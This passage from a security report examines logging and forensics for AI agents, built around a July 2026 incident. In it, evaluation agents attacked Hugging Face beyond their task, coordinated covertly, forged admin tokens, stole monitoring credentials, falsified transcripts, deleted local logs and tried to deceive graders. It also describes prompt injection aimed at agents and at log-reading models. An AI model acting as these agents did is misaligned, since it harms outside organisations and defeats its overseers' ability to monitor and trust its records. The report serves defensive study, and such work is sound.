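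Wijk and colleagues' estimated times agree well with those in OpenAI's report. They place the discovery of leaked Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 UTC on July 10, compared with 09:41 in OpenAI's report. They place the first commands that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 on July 11, compared with 16:07. This agreement supports the estimates, although both accounts rely on data from OpenAI. The accounts disagree on how many leaked credentials were found on July 10, with Wijk and colleagues mentioning two working credentials and OpenAI listing 14. An investigator would need the original messages to resolve the difference.

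The three accounts answer different questions, and they differ on why the agents attacked.

| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack? | An autonomous agent system, with the model still unknown on July 16 | Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model | About 700 agents; about 95% of the agents involved ran the internal model |
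| What did they reach? | Internal systems, several credentials and five customer datasets | 41 production workers and four private code repositories, among other things | Outside the scope of the investigation |
| Why did they attack? | To steal solutions to the benchmark | To find solutions online | Mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked |

Hugging Face inferred the motive from the agents' actions. Wijk and colleagues had much better evidence because they could read the agents' reasoning. They had a language model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' work in 89. It estimated that about 60% of the agents joined mainly to understand or reach the scorer. The team did not have time to check these classifications closely. Most agents had several reasons, so the two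 accounts differ only in emphasis.

HiddenLayer (2026), a security company outside all of these organizations, provided a fourth, partial view. It identified two public repositories where the agents had left data for one another, and collected the repositories' contents and commit histories. A commit history lists successive changes to a repository, so it can preserve evidence even when neither the attacker's operator nor the victim has a complete log.

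Wijk and colleagues investigated independently and without payment, but they did not conduct a full audit. OpenAI selected the data and could redact non-public information, though the team says nothing else important to their conclusions was removed without a note in the text. There was so much text that they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in API credits. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time. It was also one of the two models in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

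### How shared credentials and the message board obscured responsibility

OpenAI had given many agents the same Artifactory credential, so an investigator could not tell the agents apart by the account in the log. Agents also used Hugging Face users' leaked credentials. An access log would list those users as the source of the requests, even though they had nothing to do with the attack.

The message board caused a less familiar problem by separating the record of a harmful request from the record of how its credential was obtained. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the others. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal one of the server's own credentials. That credential was also posted there, and an agent in a separate evaluation used it to retrieve more data. A trace of that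 agent's run could contain the harmful request and the message with the credential, but not the upload that had exposed it. To find the upload, an investigator would have to identify who wrote the message and then find that agent's transcript.

Memory poisoning leaves a similar break between two runs. But a team that gives its agents a memory store knows about it and can log every read and write. OpenAI had not planned for Artifactory to carry messages. The agents wrote many of their messages as directory names, so these operations would look like ordinary repository traffic to a monitor that did not examine the text.

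Wijk and colleagues used the text itself to reconnect the runs. To test how complete their transcripts were, they searched for the action that had written each of 100 randomly sampled messages. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but estimated that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of the activity because parts were missing. They also found agents exchanging information through other services, though they believe this was a small share of the total.

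The names on the messages did not reliably show who wrote them. Agents chose their own names, and nothing prevented one agent from using another's. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. An investigator who grouped messages by name would have attributed that action to the wrong agent. The transcript in which an agent wrote a message is much better evidence of who sent it.

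Even perfect records would not always identify a single responsible agent. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work that began with this coordinator. If one agent asks for a way into a system, another finds a credential and a third uses it, a log can show what each agent did, but people still have to decide how to assign responsibility.

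Giving each run its own credential would have made the attack much easier to trace, because Artifactory's log could then have shown which run made a request. But this would not have been enough by itself, because on July 9 agents obtained Artifactory access tokens without logging in, and on July 13 they forged an administrator's token. The operator should therefore also record which sandbox each request came from, using information that the agent does not supply.

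### What OpenAI says its safeguards would have caught

OpenAI ran these evaluations without several safeguards that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. After the incident it tested some of them on the recorded runs and on new ones. OpenAI reports the following results:

- The filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe.
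- The "auto-review" feature in Codex, in which a second model checks calls that need extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.
- Monitoring of the models' reasoning, as OpenAI now runs it, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI ran these retrospective tests itself, and the independent investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. The result for the cybersecurity filters is weak evidence about the intrusion, because ExploitGym's tasks involve attacking software. A filter that flags such attacks would also flag an agent doing the benchmark as intended.

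The auto-review test is more relevant because it concerns individual actions. OpenAI calls the test preliminary and does not report the number of runs or the false-alarm rate. The evaluations involved tens of thousands of agents, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alerts.

The claim about reasoning is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans and began looking for Hugging Face material on July 8. But OpenAI had received an alert two weeks before the intrusion, and staff had allowed the run to continue. Its new procedure addresses this more directly: teams that receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

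OpenAI also tested whether its usual instructions and harness would have prevented the behaviour. In preliminary experiments with the production version of Codex, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. These experiments don't show whether a monitor would notice the remaining cases.

### When the record itself is false

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The falsifications they detected were all small. They looked for larger or subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out because a successful falsification would be hard to notice.

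This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report, which says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. The two statements may refer to different material. OpenAI makes its claim while discussing the models' behavior during training, whereas Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from the July evaluations. Or OpenAI's monitors may use a different copy of the data. Neither report explains the difference, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

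Even a few false entries change how an investigator should use the rest. A record that an agent can influence may be accurate, but the investigator needs other evidence before relying on it. This applies to tool results from a machine the agent controls, and to the log that Hugging Face recovered, because the agents had administrator rights on the sandbox where it was stored. The company's comparison of the log with its own server records gives good reason to trust entries about actions that reached Hugging Face, but those records can't confirm what the agents did elsewhere.

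### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

The best protection is to send each record to a machine the agent can't control, as soon as the event happens. The incident provides some evidence that this helps. Several agents realized they could edit or delete log files inside their own containers but correctly concluded that OpenAI's main record was elsewhere, and some of them deleted the local files anyway.

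Separation is harder to maintain when an agent can gain new permissions. On July 19, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. An attacker might be able to use such credentials to interfere with data collection, though access to them doesn't prove that the agents altered any monitoring data. The account that sends log entries should be able to add new ones but not read, change or delete old ones, and the credentials for managing the log should be stored where the agent's systems can't reach them.

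Append-only storage can enforce part of this. Wijk and colleagues had to search the transcripts for signs that agents had edited or deleted messages on the board. They found attempts but no successes, and considered it unlikely that anyone had materially altered their copy. An append-only record of every change would have let them check this directly. But append-only storage protects records only if agents can't disable it. Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory more than once, so a rule that its administrators could switch off would have offered little protection.

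### How a hash chain exposes later changes

A *hash chain* makes it possible to check whether anyone has changed a stored log. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Any change to an old entry therefore changes its hash and every hash after it. The example below hashes the four malicious calls in the RedScalar run, using a toy hash simple enough to check by hand. Each hash is found by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number of characters in the tool's name, and keeping the last three digits. The starting value is 5.

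Suppose an attacker later replaces "git_add_ssh_key", which has 15 characters, with a harmless-looking "git_list_files", which has 14.

| Entry | Original tool name | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | git_add_ssh_key | 7 × 5 + 15 = 50 | 7 × 5 + 14 = 49 |
| 2 | get_received_emails | 7 × 50 + 19 = 369 | 7 × 49 + 19 = 362 |
| 3 | verify_github_account | 7 × 369 + 21 = 2,604, so 604 | 7 × 362 + 21 = 2,555, so 555 |
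| 4 | clear_working_memory | 7 × 604 + 20 = 4,248, so 248 | 7 × 555 + 20 = 3,905, so 905 |

If the attacker changes only the name in the first entry, its stored hash of 50 no longer matches its content, and anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can hide the change by replacing all four hashes with the values in the last column, because the altered log is then internally consistent. The team therefore has to save the latest hash somewhere else at regular intervals. If another machine has stored 248 for entry 4, an altered log that produces 905 will not match it.

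The toy version is weak because any other 15-character tool name would give the same result. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, whose output depends on every character of the entry. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different entry with the same hash.

A hash chain can't show whether an entry was true when software wrote it. Suppose the agent registers the SSH key but controls the harness and makes it log "git_list_files" from the start. The chain will begin with 49 and end with 905, the other machine will store 905, and every later check will succeed. A chain added to the July transcripts would have protected the false entries just as well as the true ones.

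The chain also doesn't protect entries that an attacker changes before the other machine next saves a hash. If that machine saves one every minute, an attacker with full control of the log has up to a minute to rewrite the newest entries. Saving the hash more often shortens this period, but computing the hashes on the receiving machine is better still, because the agent can't rewrite them there.

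### Signatures and sequence numbers

The logging software uses a secret key to add a *digital signature* to an entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry has not changed since it was signed. As in MemLineage, this stops outsiders from adding entries under a false name, but only while the secret key remains secret.

In the July attack, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens and created an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted as genuine. On July 19, agents in a separate run found the same key material in files left over from the earlier activity and created another administrator token. An agent that stole a log's signing key could likewise give false entries valid signatures. That key should therefore be kept on a separate collector or in dedicated hardware, never on the machine where the agent works.

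The agents also had to deal with forged messages, and some began to sign their own after the accidental impersonation on July 13. Wijk and colleagues found at least 19 agents that published keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. Valid signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but nobody had verified who held the key when it first appeared. In at least one case, an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Security teams can make the same mistakes with their own logs if they trust a key without verifying who holds it or rely on a signed record without checking its signature.

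*Sequence numbers* expose missing entries. If the harness numbers each event before sending it, and the collector receives 41, 42 and 45, events 43 and 44 are missing. In the July transcripts, such numbers could have shown how many events each container reset removed, but not what those events were or whether the loss was accidental.

The numbering has to survive a restart, but Claude Code's doesn't, so a collector also needs an identifier for the process to tell a restart from a gap. Sequence numbers also don't reveal a loss at the end of a log, because the collector has no later number to compare. A final event count or a regular "still running" message can reveal this loss. One of the agents posted automatic status messages to the board so that others could tell when its container had been reset.

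### Comparing records from different layers

A second record of the same event can expose a false entry in the first, if the agent could not influence both. For example, a transcript may contain a harmless command while the kernel's record shows a different program starting at that moment, or a tool may report that it deleted a file that is still on the server. Software can check for such conflicts by looking for tool calls with no matching process, processes with no matching call, and reported results that the receiving service did not record.

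Comparing records works only if they are independent. If a harness writes a transcript and exports a trace of the same run, agreement between them proves little because one compromised program could have produced both. A kernel monitor may not be independent either. On July 9, an agent gained administrator access to the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and might have been able to interfere with a monitor running there. Records from a separate network gateway or from the service that received the request would have been safer to rely on.

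For the attack on Hugging Face, an investigator could compare OpenAI's transcripts with Hugging Face's server records. Because the agents gained administrator access to at least one Hugging Face machine, the best evidence would come from Hugging Face systems they never controlled. Even records nobody has tampered with are unlikely to match exactly. In the timeline as Schneier quotes it, the first recovered action is at 02:28 UTC on July 9, six hours before OpenAI's first listed command on the outside sandbox. Hugging Face also recovered the agents' submissions to the code-testing service, which may account for the earlier start. Before treating a mismatch as tampering, an investigator should check for ordinary causes such as different definitions, inaccurate clocks and lost entries.

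### How far to trust reasoning records

Access to the agents' reasoning differed greatly among the three investigations. Hugging Face had none of it when it identified the attack. Wijk and colleagues had the full text of the reasoning in every transcript they reviewed, but their published report paraphrases many passages. Most companies that use agents are closer to Hugging Face's position, because products such as Codex and Claude Code don't give them the full reasoning.

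The full text was very informative where it was available. OpenAI describes the models as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive automated graders. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, many agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then continued. The agents also seemed to have little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though anyone who read the full transcript could see it. This openness is good evidence that a monitor could have detected the plan in July 2026.

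The incident is weaker evidence about other models and situations. The agents believed a scorer would check how they had solved the task, and they tried to fool it mainly by making their actions look legitimate. An agent that expected a monitor to read its reasoning might write something different. Training that penalizes suspicious statements more effectively than suspicious actions could also teach a model to leave out the statements.

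Missing statements are therefore hard to interpret. Wijk and colleagues searched for reasoning about how to avoid detection by people and found only rare and weak examples. The agents may rarely have had this aim, or may have had it without writing it down, or the language model that searched the transcripts may have missed the clearest cases. The team warned that its scans could not rule out stronger examples. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the agent's behaviour seem more reasonable than it was.

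An agent's reasoning can be honest but factually wrong. The agents believed that the ExploitGym scorer would read their transcripts, and many organized their work around deceiving it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI used no scorer that read transcripts. The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers and could have received full marks by submitting them. Their reasoning explains why they attacked Hugging Face, but an investigator who relied on it to describe OpenAI's systems would have reported a safeguard that apparently did not exist.

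The same agent may also report one event accurately and another inaccurately. The agent that started the main message board later wrote that many others had discovered messaging at the same time. But according to Wijk and colleagues, its own first message had led others to begin posting, and the order of messages on the board was enough to correct the claim. On July 11, an agent wrote that it had made a Hugging Face server return a private file. That claim could be checked against Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which describes the same disclosure, but no server log could confirm why the agent wanted the file.

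## What collection costs: storage, privacy, retention and new risks

OpenAI had kept the text of its agents' work, so Wijk and colleagues could study why the agents attacked Hugging Face. A company that keeps the same kind of record has to pay for storage, and its agents run slightly slower (by 0.2% to 8% in the tests of kernel monitoring). The company also holds a searchable copy of its employees' prompts, its customers' emails and any passwords the agents came across. Storage is the easiest of these problems to reduce.

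### Storing each piece of text once

The harness sends the model the whole context on every call, so a log of complete requests contains the same text many times over. Suppose a run has 100 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The first request contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 200,000. If n is the number of turns and a the number of tokens each one adds, the totals are:

complete requests: a × n(n + 1)/2 = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10,100,000 tokens

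additions only: a × n = 2,000 × 100 = 200,000 tokens

At 4 bytes per token, the complete requests take up about 40 MB and the additions about 0.8 MB. Over 180 days, a company with 1,000 such runs a day would accumulate about 7.3 TB by storing complete requests, or 144 GB by storing only the additions. The ratio between the two totals is (n + 1)/2, so it grows with the length of the run. Compression can narrow the gap because consecutive requests are nearly identical, but only if the storage system compresses them together.

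When Claude Code exports complete requests, each request body contains the full conversation history and every retry produces another event, according to Anthropic. The default limit of 60 KB per event reduces the volume, but requests in the example exceed it from the eighth turn onwards. The export would still come to about 5.8 MB, seven times the size of the additions. If truncation keeps the start of each request, it would discard the newest text. Of the 100 events, 93 would contain the same opening 15,000 tokens, and a hostile page from turn 50 would not appear in any event.

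Older records can also go to cheaper storage. Grafana Labs describes a system that holds recent model calls in a database for fast searches and keeps compressed copies in object storage until the retention period ends. Slower access to old runs is usually acceptable when an investigation will take days anyway.

### Rebuilding the exact context

A log of additions is enough to rebuild a request only if the harness never removes or rewrites anything. Most harnesses do both, so the log also has to include:

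- *Truncation.* If the harness shortens a long tool result, the log should contain the original and the position of the cut. A hostile sentence after the cut never reached the model.
- *Summaries.* After compaction, an investigator needs the text of the summary and the identifiers of the messages it replaced.
- *Changed instructions.* A new system prompt, a new tool definition or text from a hook can alter the context in the middle of a run. The log should give the new text, its position and the turn at which it took effect.

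Suppose the harness in the example compacts the context after turn 60, replacing the oldest 110,000 of its 120,000 tokens with a 5,000-token summary. The request at turn 61 then has 17,000 tokens. An investigator who added up the turns would reconstruct a request of 122,000 tokens and might conclude that the model still received the hostile page, when it received only a summary. Anthropic's compaction event for Claude Code would reveal the mistake, because it gives approximate token counts before and after compaction. It doesn't include the summary, so the investigator would have to find that in an exported request or a transcript.

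A team can check its reconstructions by saving a hash of every complete request. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so 100 of them add only 3.2 kB. If a rebuilt request has a different hash, the log is missing a change, but the hash can't show which one. Saving a complete request every 20 turns would narrow the search. This would add 600,000 tokens, bringing the total to 3.2 MB, which is still less than a tenth of the space needed to store every request in full.

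### Sampling before and after a run ends

Many monitoring systems save money by *sampling*, which means keeping only some traces. The selection can happen when a run starts or after it ends.

Software that chooses which runs to keep as they start never has to store the rejected ones, but it has very little information to base the choice on. OpenTelemetry lists the fields of a model call that can matter for sampling and should therefore be available when the span begins: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. All of these would be the same in the RedScalar run with or without the attack.

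Sampling after a run ends lets the collector choose which runs to keep based on what happened in them. It could keep every run that registered an SSH key, raised an alert or included a refused call, along with a small random share of the rest. The collector has to hold all of a run's records until the run ends, which can mean hours of data for a long coding session. It also discards most runs in which nothing looks wrong at the time, such as a session in which an agent saves a poisoned memory entry.

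Random sampling is especially bad for capturing attacks that span two sessions. If a team keeps each session independently with probability p, the chance of keeping both sessions of an attack is p². At a 10% sampling rate, out of 100 such attacks, the team would on average have both sessions for 1, only one session for 18 and neither for 81. To have both sessions for half of these attacks, it would need to keep about 71% of all sessions.

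A better method is to sample groups of related sessions. The team could choose 10% of its memory stores at random and keep every session that used one of them. If the stores are equally busy, the team would store about as much data as before but have both halves of about ten attacks. Grouping by user would not work as well because it can separate the two halves. In the Harlow Paper example, one employee's session saved the false account number and another employee's session sent the payment to it.

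A team can also sample spans while keeping all the text. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow a hook that uploads message content to separate storage, and they recommend running it regardless of the sampling decision. But the span would normally hold the reference to the uploaded text, so if sampling discards the span, investigators need another index to find the text. The conventions don't yet describe a common way to record these references.

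Some telemetry is lost unintentionally. Anthropic says its Agent SDK, a library for building agents on Claude Code, exports traces and logs every five seconds by default. If the collector is unreachable, the agent keeps working and the software drops the telemetry without raising an error in the application. If the process is killed, any records not yet exported are lost. An attack that ends by crashing the agent could therefore destroy the records of its last few seconds.

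### How much text to capture

Instead of discarding whole runs, a team can keep records of every run and limit how much text they contain.

| Approach | What the team has when an alert arrives | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full capture | All the text from every run | Storage, and a large store of sensitive text | Anyone who breaks into the log can read everything |
| Triggered capture | Metadata from before the trigger and full text from then on | Rules that reliably start the capture | Attacks that set off no rule, and text that left the context earlier |
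| Metadata with content on demand | Metadata from every run, and text that an investigator can request | A second store and an approval process | Text that has expired, or that an attacker has changed |

Triggered capture can still record what an agent saw before the trigger, because each request repeats the earlier context. If a rule started the capture when the RedScalar agent registered the key, the next complete request would normally still contain the release page. A rule that responded only to the call that cleared the memory could start the capture too late, since that call may have removed the page from the context.

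Retrieving content on demand is only as reliable as the place it is stored. Grafana Labs' default mode for coding agents sends only metadata and leaves conversations on the developer's machine, where a compromised agent with access to the files could edit them before anyone retrieves them. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive text, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content externally and recording references to it on the spans, partly because the external store can have its own access controls. External storage is probably the best compromise for agents that read outside material and can also take harmful actions, because it preserves the evidence without exposing it to everyone who uses the monitoring dashboard.

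Grafana Labs also offers a middle mode called "no_tool_content". Judging by its name, it leaves out tool results, which often contain whole files. But an indirect prompt injection usually enters the context through a tool result, so a team that leaves these out would lose the text it is most likely to need.

### What products record by default

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default but should let users opt in. The reasons are storage costs, legal requirements, and the need to separate access to user data from access to operational data. The conventions describe recording text directly on spans as suitable where the volume is manageable and either privacy rules don't apply or the storage complies with them, such as in a test environment.

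Claude Code follows a similar rule. By default, it records the length of a prompt but omits the text of prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results. The record of a RedScalar-style attack would therefore contain tool names, times and sizes, but not the address of the release page or the key.

The defaults still identify people, because the events include an email address when a developer signs in with a Claude account. Anthropic's *Monitoring* reference for Cowork says that the address is always included, along with the folders the user has selected in the desktop app. A folder name such as "Smith divorce" could reveal confidential information even if the events contain no prompt text.

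By contrast, Agent Beacon, an open-source tool that collects telemetry from several coding agents, records full telemetry by default and lets users leave out prompts, command output and raw file changes, according to Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon*. Its "retention modes" determine which content it keeps, not for how long. One mode redacts the configured fields on the local machine and limits their size before saving them. Another keeps the configured fields in logs that the customer controls.

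| Software | Text in the default record | How a team changes this |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions | None | Opt in to text on spans, or store it elsewhere |
| Claude Code | None of the prompts, responses, tool arguments or results | Separate settings for each, plus one for complete requests |
| Agent Beacon | Full telemetry | Choose a mode that redacts content or leaves it out |

The default settings of OpenTelemetry and Claude Code suit a company that has not yet decided who may read its agents' conversations. However, Agent Beacon's defaults would preserve more evidence if an attack happened before the company made that decision.

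The data a company collects may differ from what a product collects by default. The setup tool from LangWatch, an observability vendor, turns on Claude Code's settings for exporting prompts, tool details, tool content and complete requests, because LangWatch considers traces without content much less useful. A developer who runs the tool to debug an agent may start exporting the contents of every file the agent reads.

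Turning on prompt logging in Claude Code also turns on logging of response text, unless the administrator has set response logging separately. Recent versions put the prompt in two fields, "prompt" and "prompt_text", so a filter that removes only the first leaves a full copy in the second. A team should test its setup by sending a prompt with an invented secret and searching the log for it.

### How redaction can remove the evidence

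Agents handle personal data, trade secrets and credentials, and the email or file that contains them can also contain an attacker's instruction. In the Harlow Paper case, the false bank account number connected the email, the memory entry and the payment. An operator would have good reason to filter out bank account numbers for privacy. If the filter replaced each one with "[ACCOUNT]", the investigator could not tell whether the three records contained the same number.

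Suppose the number was 40718823. The common methods of protecting it would leave different evidence.

| Method | What the analyst has | What the investigator can still do | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | "[ACCOUNT]" | Tell that an account number was present | The number, and any match between records |
| Tokenization | "ACCT-0193" each time the number appears | Match records, and look up the number with permission | The number, if the lookup table disappears |
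| Hashing with a secret key | The same short fingerprint each time | Match records, and test a suspected number | The original number, and matches between different spellings |
| Encryption with a separate key | Unreadable text | Recover everything with permission | Ordinary searches, and all the text if the key disappears |
| Tiered access | Metadata, or the full text with permission | Read everything with permission | Nothing, as long as the text remains in the store |

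*Tokenization* here means replacing a sensitive value with a stand-in and storing the pair in a protected table. (It is unrelated to the tokens that a model processes.) It would work well for the Harlow case, because the same stand-in, "ACCT-0193", would appear in the email, the memory entry and the payment. An analyst could trace the account through all three without learning the real account number, and only the person who contacted the bank would need to look it up.

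Ordinary hashing may not keep short values private, because someone who steals the log can hash every possible value until one matches. There are only 100 million eight-digit numbers, so finding a match takes minutes. Claude Code's hash of a company's settings is opt-in because, Anthropic says, someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Even with a key, hashes match only when the inputs are identical, so "4071 8823" and "40718823" have different hashes unless the software removes spaces first. Similarly, hashes of whole web pages can't show that two different pages contain the same hostile sentence.

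Encryption preserves the most evidence. If each session has its own key, a company can delete the session's text by destroying the key, even where copies remain in backups. Editing old entries to remove a name would break the hash chains described in the previous section, but destroying a key leaves them valid if they cover the encrypted entries.

*Tiered access* leaves the text unchanged and restricts who can read it. Most analysts might see only alerts and metadata, and need a case number and a colleague's approval to read a conversation. The system should log each time someone reads one. Tiered access keeps all the evidence but does not stop an administrator who can bypass the rules, so it works best with encryption whose keys someone else controls.

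Every method that replaces individual values must find them first. Software can recognize a bank account number by its format, but a sentence such as "the patient in room 4 has stopped taking her tablets" contains no pattern to match. Filters can also remove useful data by mistake. A credential filter might remove the attacker's public SSH key from the RedScalar log, although the key is not secret and the investigator needs it.

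The choice of what to log in full can depend on where the text came from. Public web pages are unlikely to contain the company's secrets, and attackers often use them to reach an agent, so the log could keep web pages in full while redacting internal files. Claude Code uses one setting for both, but the span includes the tool's name, so a collector can keep the output of web searches and remove the output of file reads. Customer emails would still be difficult, because they come from outside the company and contain personal data.

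Detection improved considerably in Zavrak's tests when the detector had the content of arguments and responses. A company could therefore run its detector on the original text and export the score before redacting the text. But it could not later run a better detector on the unredacted text.

### The log as a target

An attacker may find more of a company's secrets in its agent logs than in any single application, because the logs combine results from email, source code and customer databases. Claude Code exports shell commands in full when tool details are on, so any password an agent includes in a command ends up in the log.

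An attacker may be able to obtain telemetry by redirecting it, without breaking into the store. In older versions of Claude Code, a developer's settings could send some of the telemetry to a different collector, even if the company had set a destination centrally. An agent that could edit those settings might have been able to do the same. According to Anthropic, versions since 2.1.217 remove conflicting destinations, and 2.1.251 closed a remaining gap in the detailed tracing mode.

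Files in a code repository can't turn on Claude Code's telemetry or choose its destination, but they can turn off a type of telemetry unless central settings, a command-line option or the environment already controls it. An attacker who persuades a developer to open a hostile repository could therefore stop that telemetry before the attack begins. Setting the telemetry exporters centrally prevents this.

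The collector's credentials also need protection. Anthropic warns against putting a collector's token in the variables of a shared cloud environment, because anyone who uses the environment can read them. A stolen write token would let an attacker add false events and, if it also allows reading, see the log. In the July incident, agents obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

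Access controls may also be less precise than a team expects. Niemi notes that Elastic's managed collection endpoint doesn't currently let users control index permissions. Elastic's own security team used a self-managed gateway instead because it already ran its own clusters.

### Injected text in a model that reads logs

A complete log contains the attacker's instructions word for word. If a language model reads the log to sort alerts or reconstruct an attack, those instructions enter that model's context. The RedScalar page could include a second message aimed at this model, such as a claim that the security team has already approved the new key. An attack that failed against the original agent might succeed against the investigator's model, which may have wider access.

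Such models are hard to avoid. Hugging Face used one to sort alerts, and Wijk and colleagues relied on one to read most of the transcripts.

Companies can limit the damage by giving the log-reading model only one tool, which submits a finding. The model then can't send data out, close an alert or change a permission, whatever it reads. The finding should cite specific log entries, which a person or ordinary software can check. For the RedScalar run, software could compare the model's list of calls with the tool records and flag a key registration missing from the list.

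Reading each record in a separate model call would stop one hostile page from affecting how the model interprets the rest of the log, but the model would miss connections between records. AlignmentCheck avoids much of the problem by leaving out tool results, though an attacker's words could still appear in the arguments of an agent's tool calls. Redaction helps little, because filters look for personal data and passwords, and an instruction to ignore an alert contains neither.

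Old logs can also mislead an ordinary agent. If a harness builds memory from earlier sessions, it could copy a hostile instruction into a new context from a transcript that the security team kept as evidence. The team should therefore store evidence where the agents' memory software can't read it.

### How long to keep records

A short retention period reduces how much data a thief can steal, but it can also delete the records of an attack's early stages before anyone detects the attack.

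On July 19, 2026, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that led to the discovery. A 30-day retention limit would already have erased everything from before June 19, including the records of the agents using Artifactory as a message board in May, 54 to 68 days before the alert. Investigators would still have had the alerts of June 27 and July 5, and might have concluded that the problem was about three weeks old instead of more than two months.

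Suspending deletion when the alert arrived on June 27 would not have helped either, because a 30-day limit would already have removed everything from before May 28, and the May activity ended on May 26. A company therefore can't rely on freezing its logs when an incident begins. OpenAI would have needed a retention limit of at least 68 days to still have the earliest notes on July 19.

Thirty days is nonetheless a common default. Claude Code, for example, deletes its local transcripts after 30 days unless someone changes the setting. It runs this cleanup in the background during a session, so if nobody starts the program on a laptop for three months, the old transcripts stay there. Certain errors in the settings files can also pause the cleanup.

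Since version 2.1.227, Claude Code has sent an event after each cleanup, listing the retention period, the number of transcripts it deleted and the number of old files it failed to delete. This event can help an investigator tell routine deletion from tampering, and a privacy officer check whether machines are deleting data. The privacy officer's check is incomplete, because the cleanup doesn't cover some files and a session that ends early may not send the event.

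Retention limits can differ by type of record. Hashes, tool names and times take little space and reveal less than full conversations, so a company might keep them for a year and the conversation text for three months. The sources of an agent's memory entries need a separate rule. In the Harlow case, 28 days passed between the fraudulent email and the supplier's complaint, which a 30-day limit would only just have covered. It is safer to keep the source of a memory entry for as long as the entry, or anything the agent derived from it, can still influence an agent, and for some months after that.

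### The EU's logging duties and data protection

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for logs from "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, but writing software would not by itself make a coding agent high-risk.

Three articles cover logs:

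- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out. The events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*.
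- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu makes an exception where other law says otherwise, and mentions data protection law in particular.
- Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. The appliedAI Institute adds that deployers must report serious incidents to the provider first, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

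These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the regulation to July 8, and it took effect on July 27, according to Cooley. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The December 2027 date covers AI used in employment, which National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists among the postponed areas.

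Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. It also requires organizations to stop keeping the data in a form that identifies people once the purpose no longer requires it. Security can be a legitimate purpose, but a company still has to justify each type of data it collects. The possibility that prompts might be useful one day would be a weak reason to keep all of them for years.

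The two laws conflict less than they seem to, because Article 12 requires a record of relevant events and its general wording doesn't require the full text of every conversation. A company could keep tool calls, decisions and tokenized identities for six months and delete most of the text sooner. If outside text can manipulate the agent, a regulator might reasonably consider the source of each input relevant too. The company could identify the source by an address and a hash, without keeping a full copy.

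Article 19's six-month minimum covers logs that the system generates automatically, so a company that automatically logs everything might have to keep text it never needed to log. The exception for data protection law could remove that obligation, but the company would have to establish how it applies, so it is simpler to decide what to log before the system goes into use.

### What the records reveal about workers

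Employers can also use security telemetry to measure employees. Besides security events, Claude Code can report lines of code, commits, pull requests and active time, with a separate count for the time the user spends typing and reading. When the data includes email addresses, a manager could use these figures to rank developers. They would be a poor measure of work, since deleting unnecessary code may be more useful than adding code.

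Security teams rarely need these metrics to trace an attack. Claude Code exports metrics and events separately, so a company can collect only the events. It can also replace email addresses with tokens and look up a name only when an investigation requires it. The events still show when someone was working, and prompts may reveal that an employee was struggling with a task or used the agent for a private question.

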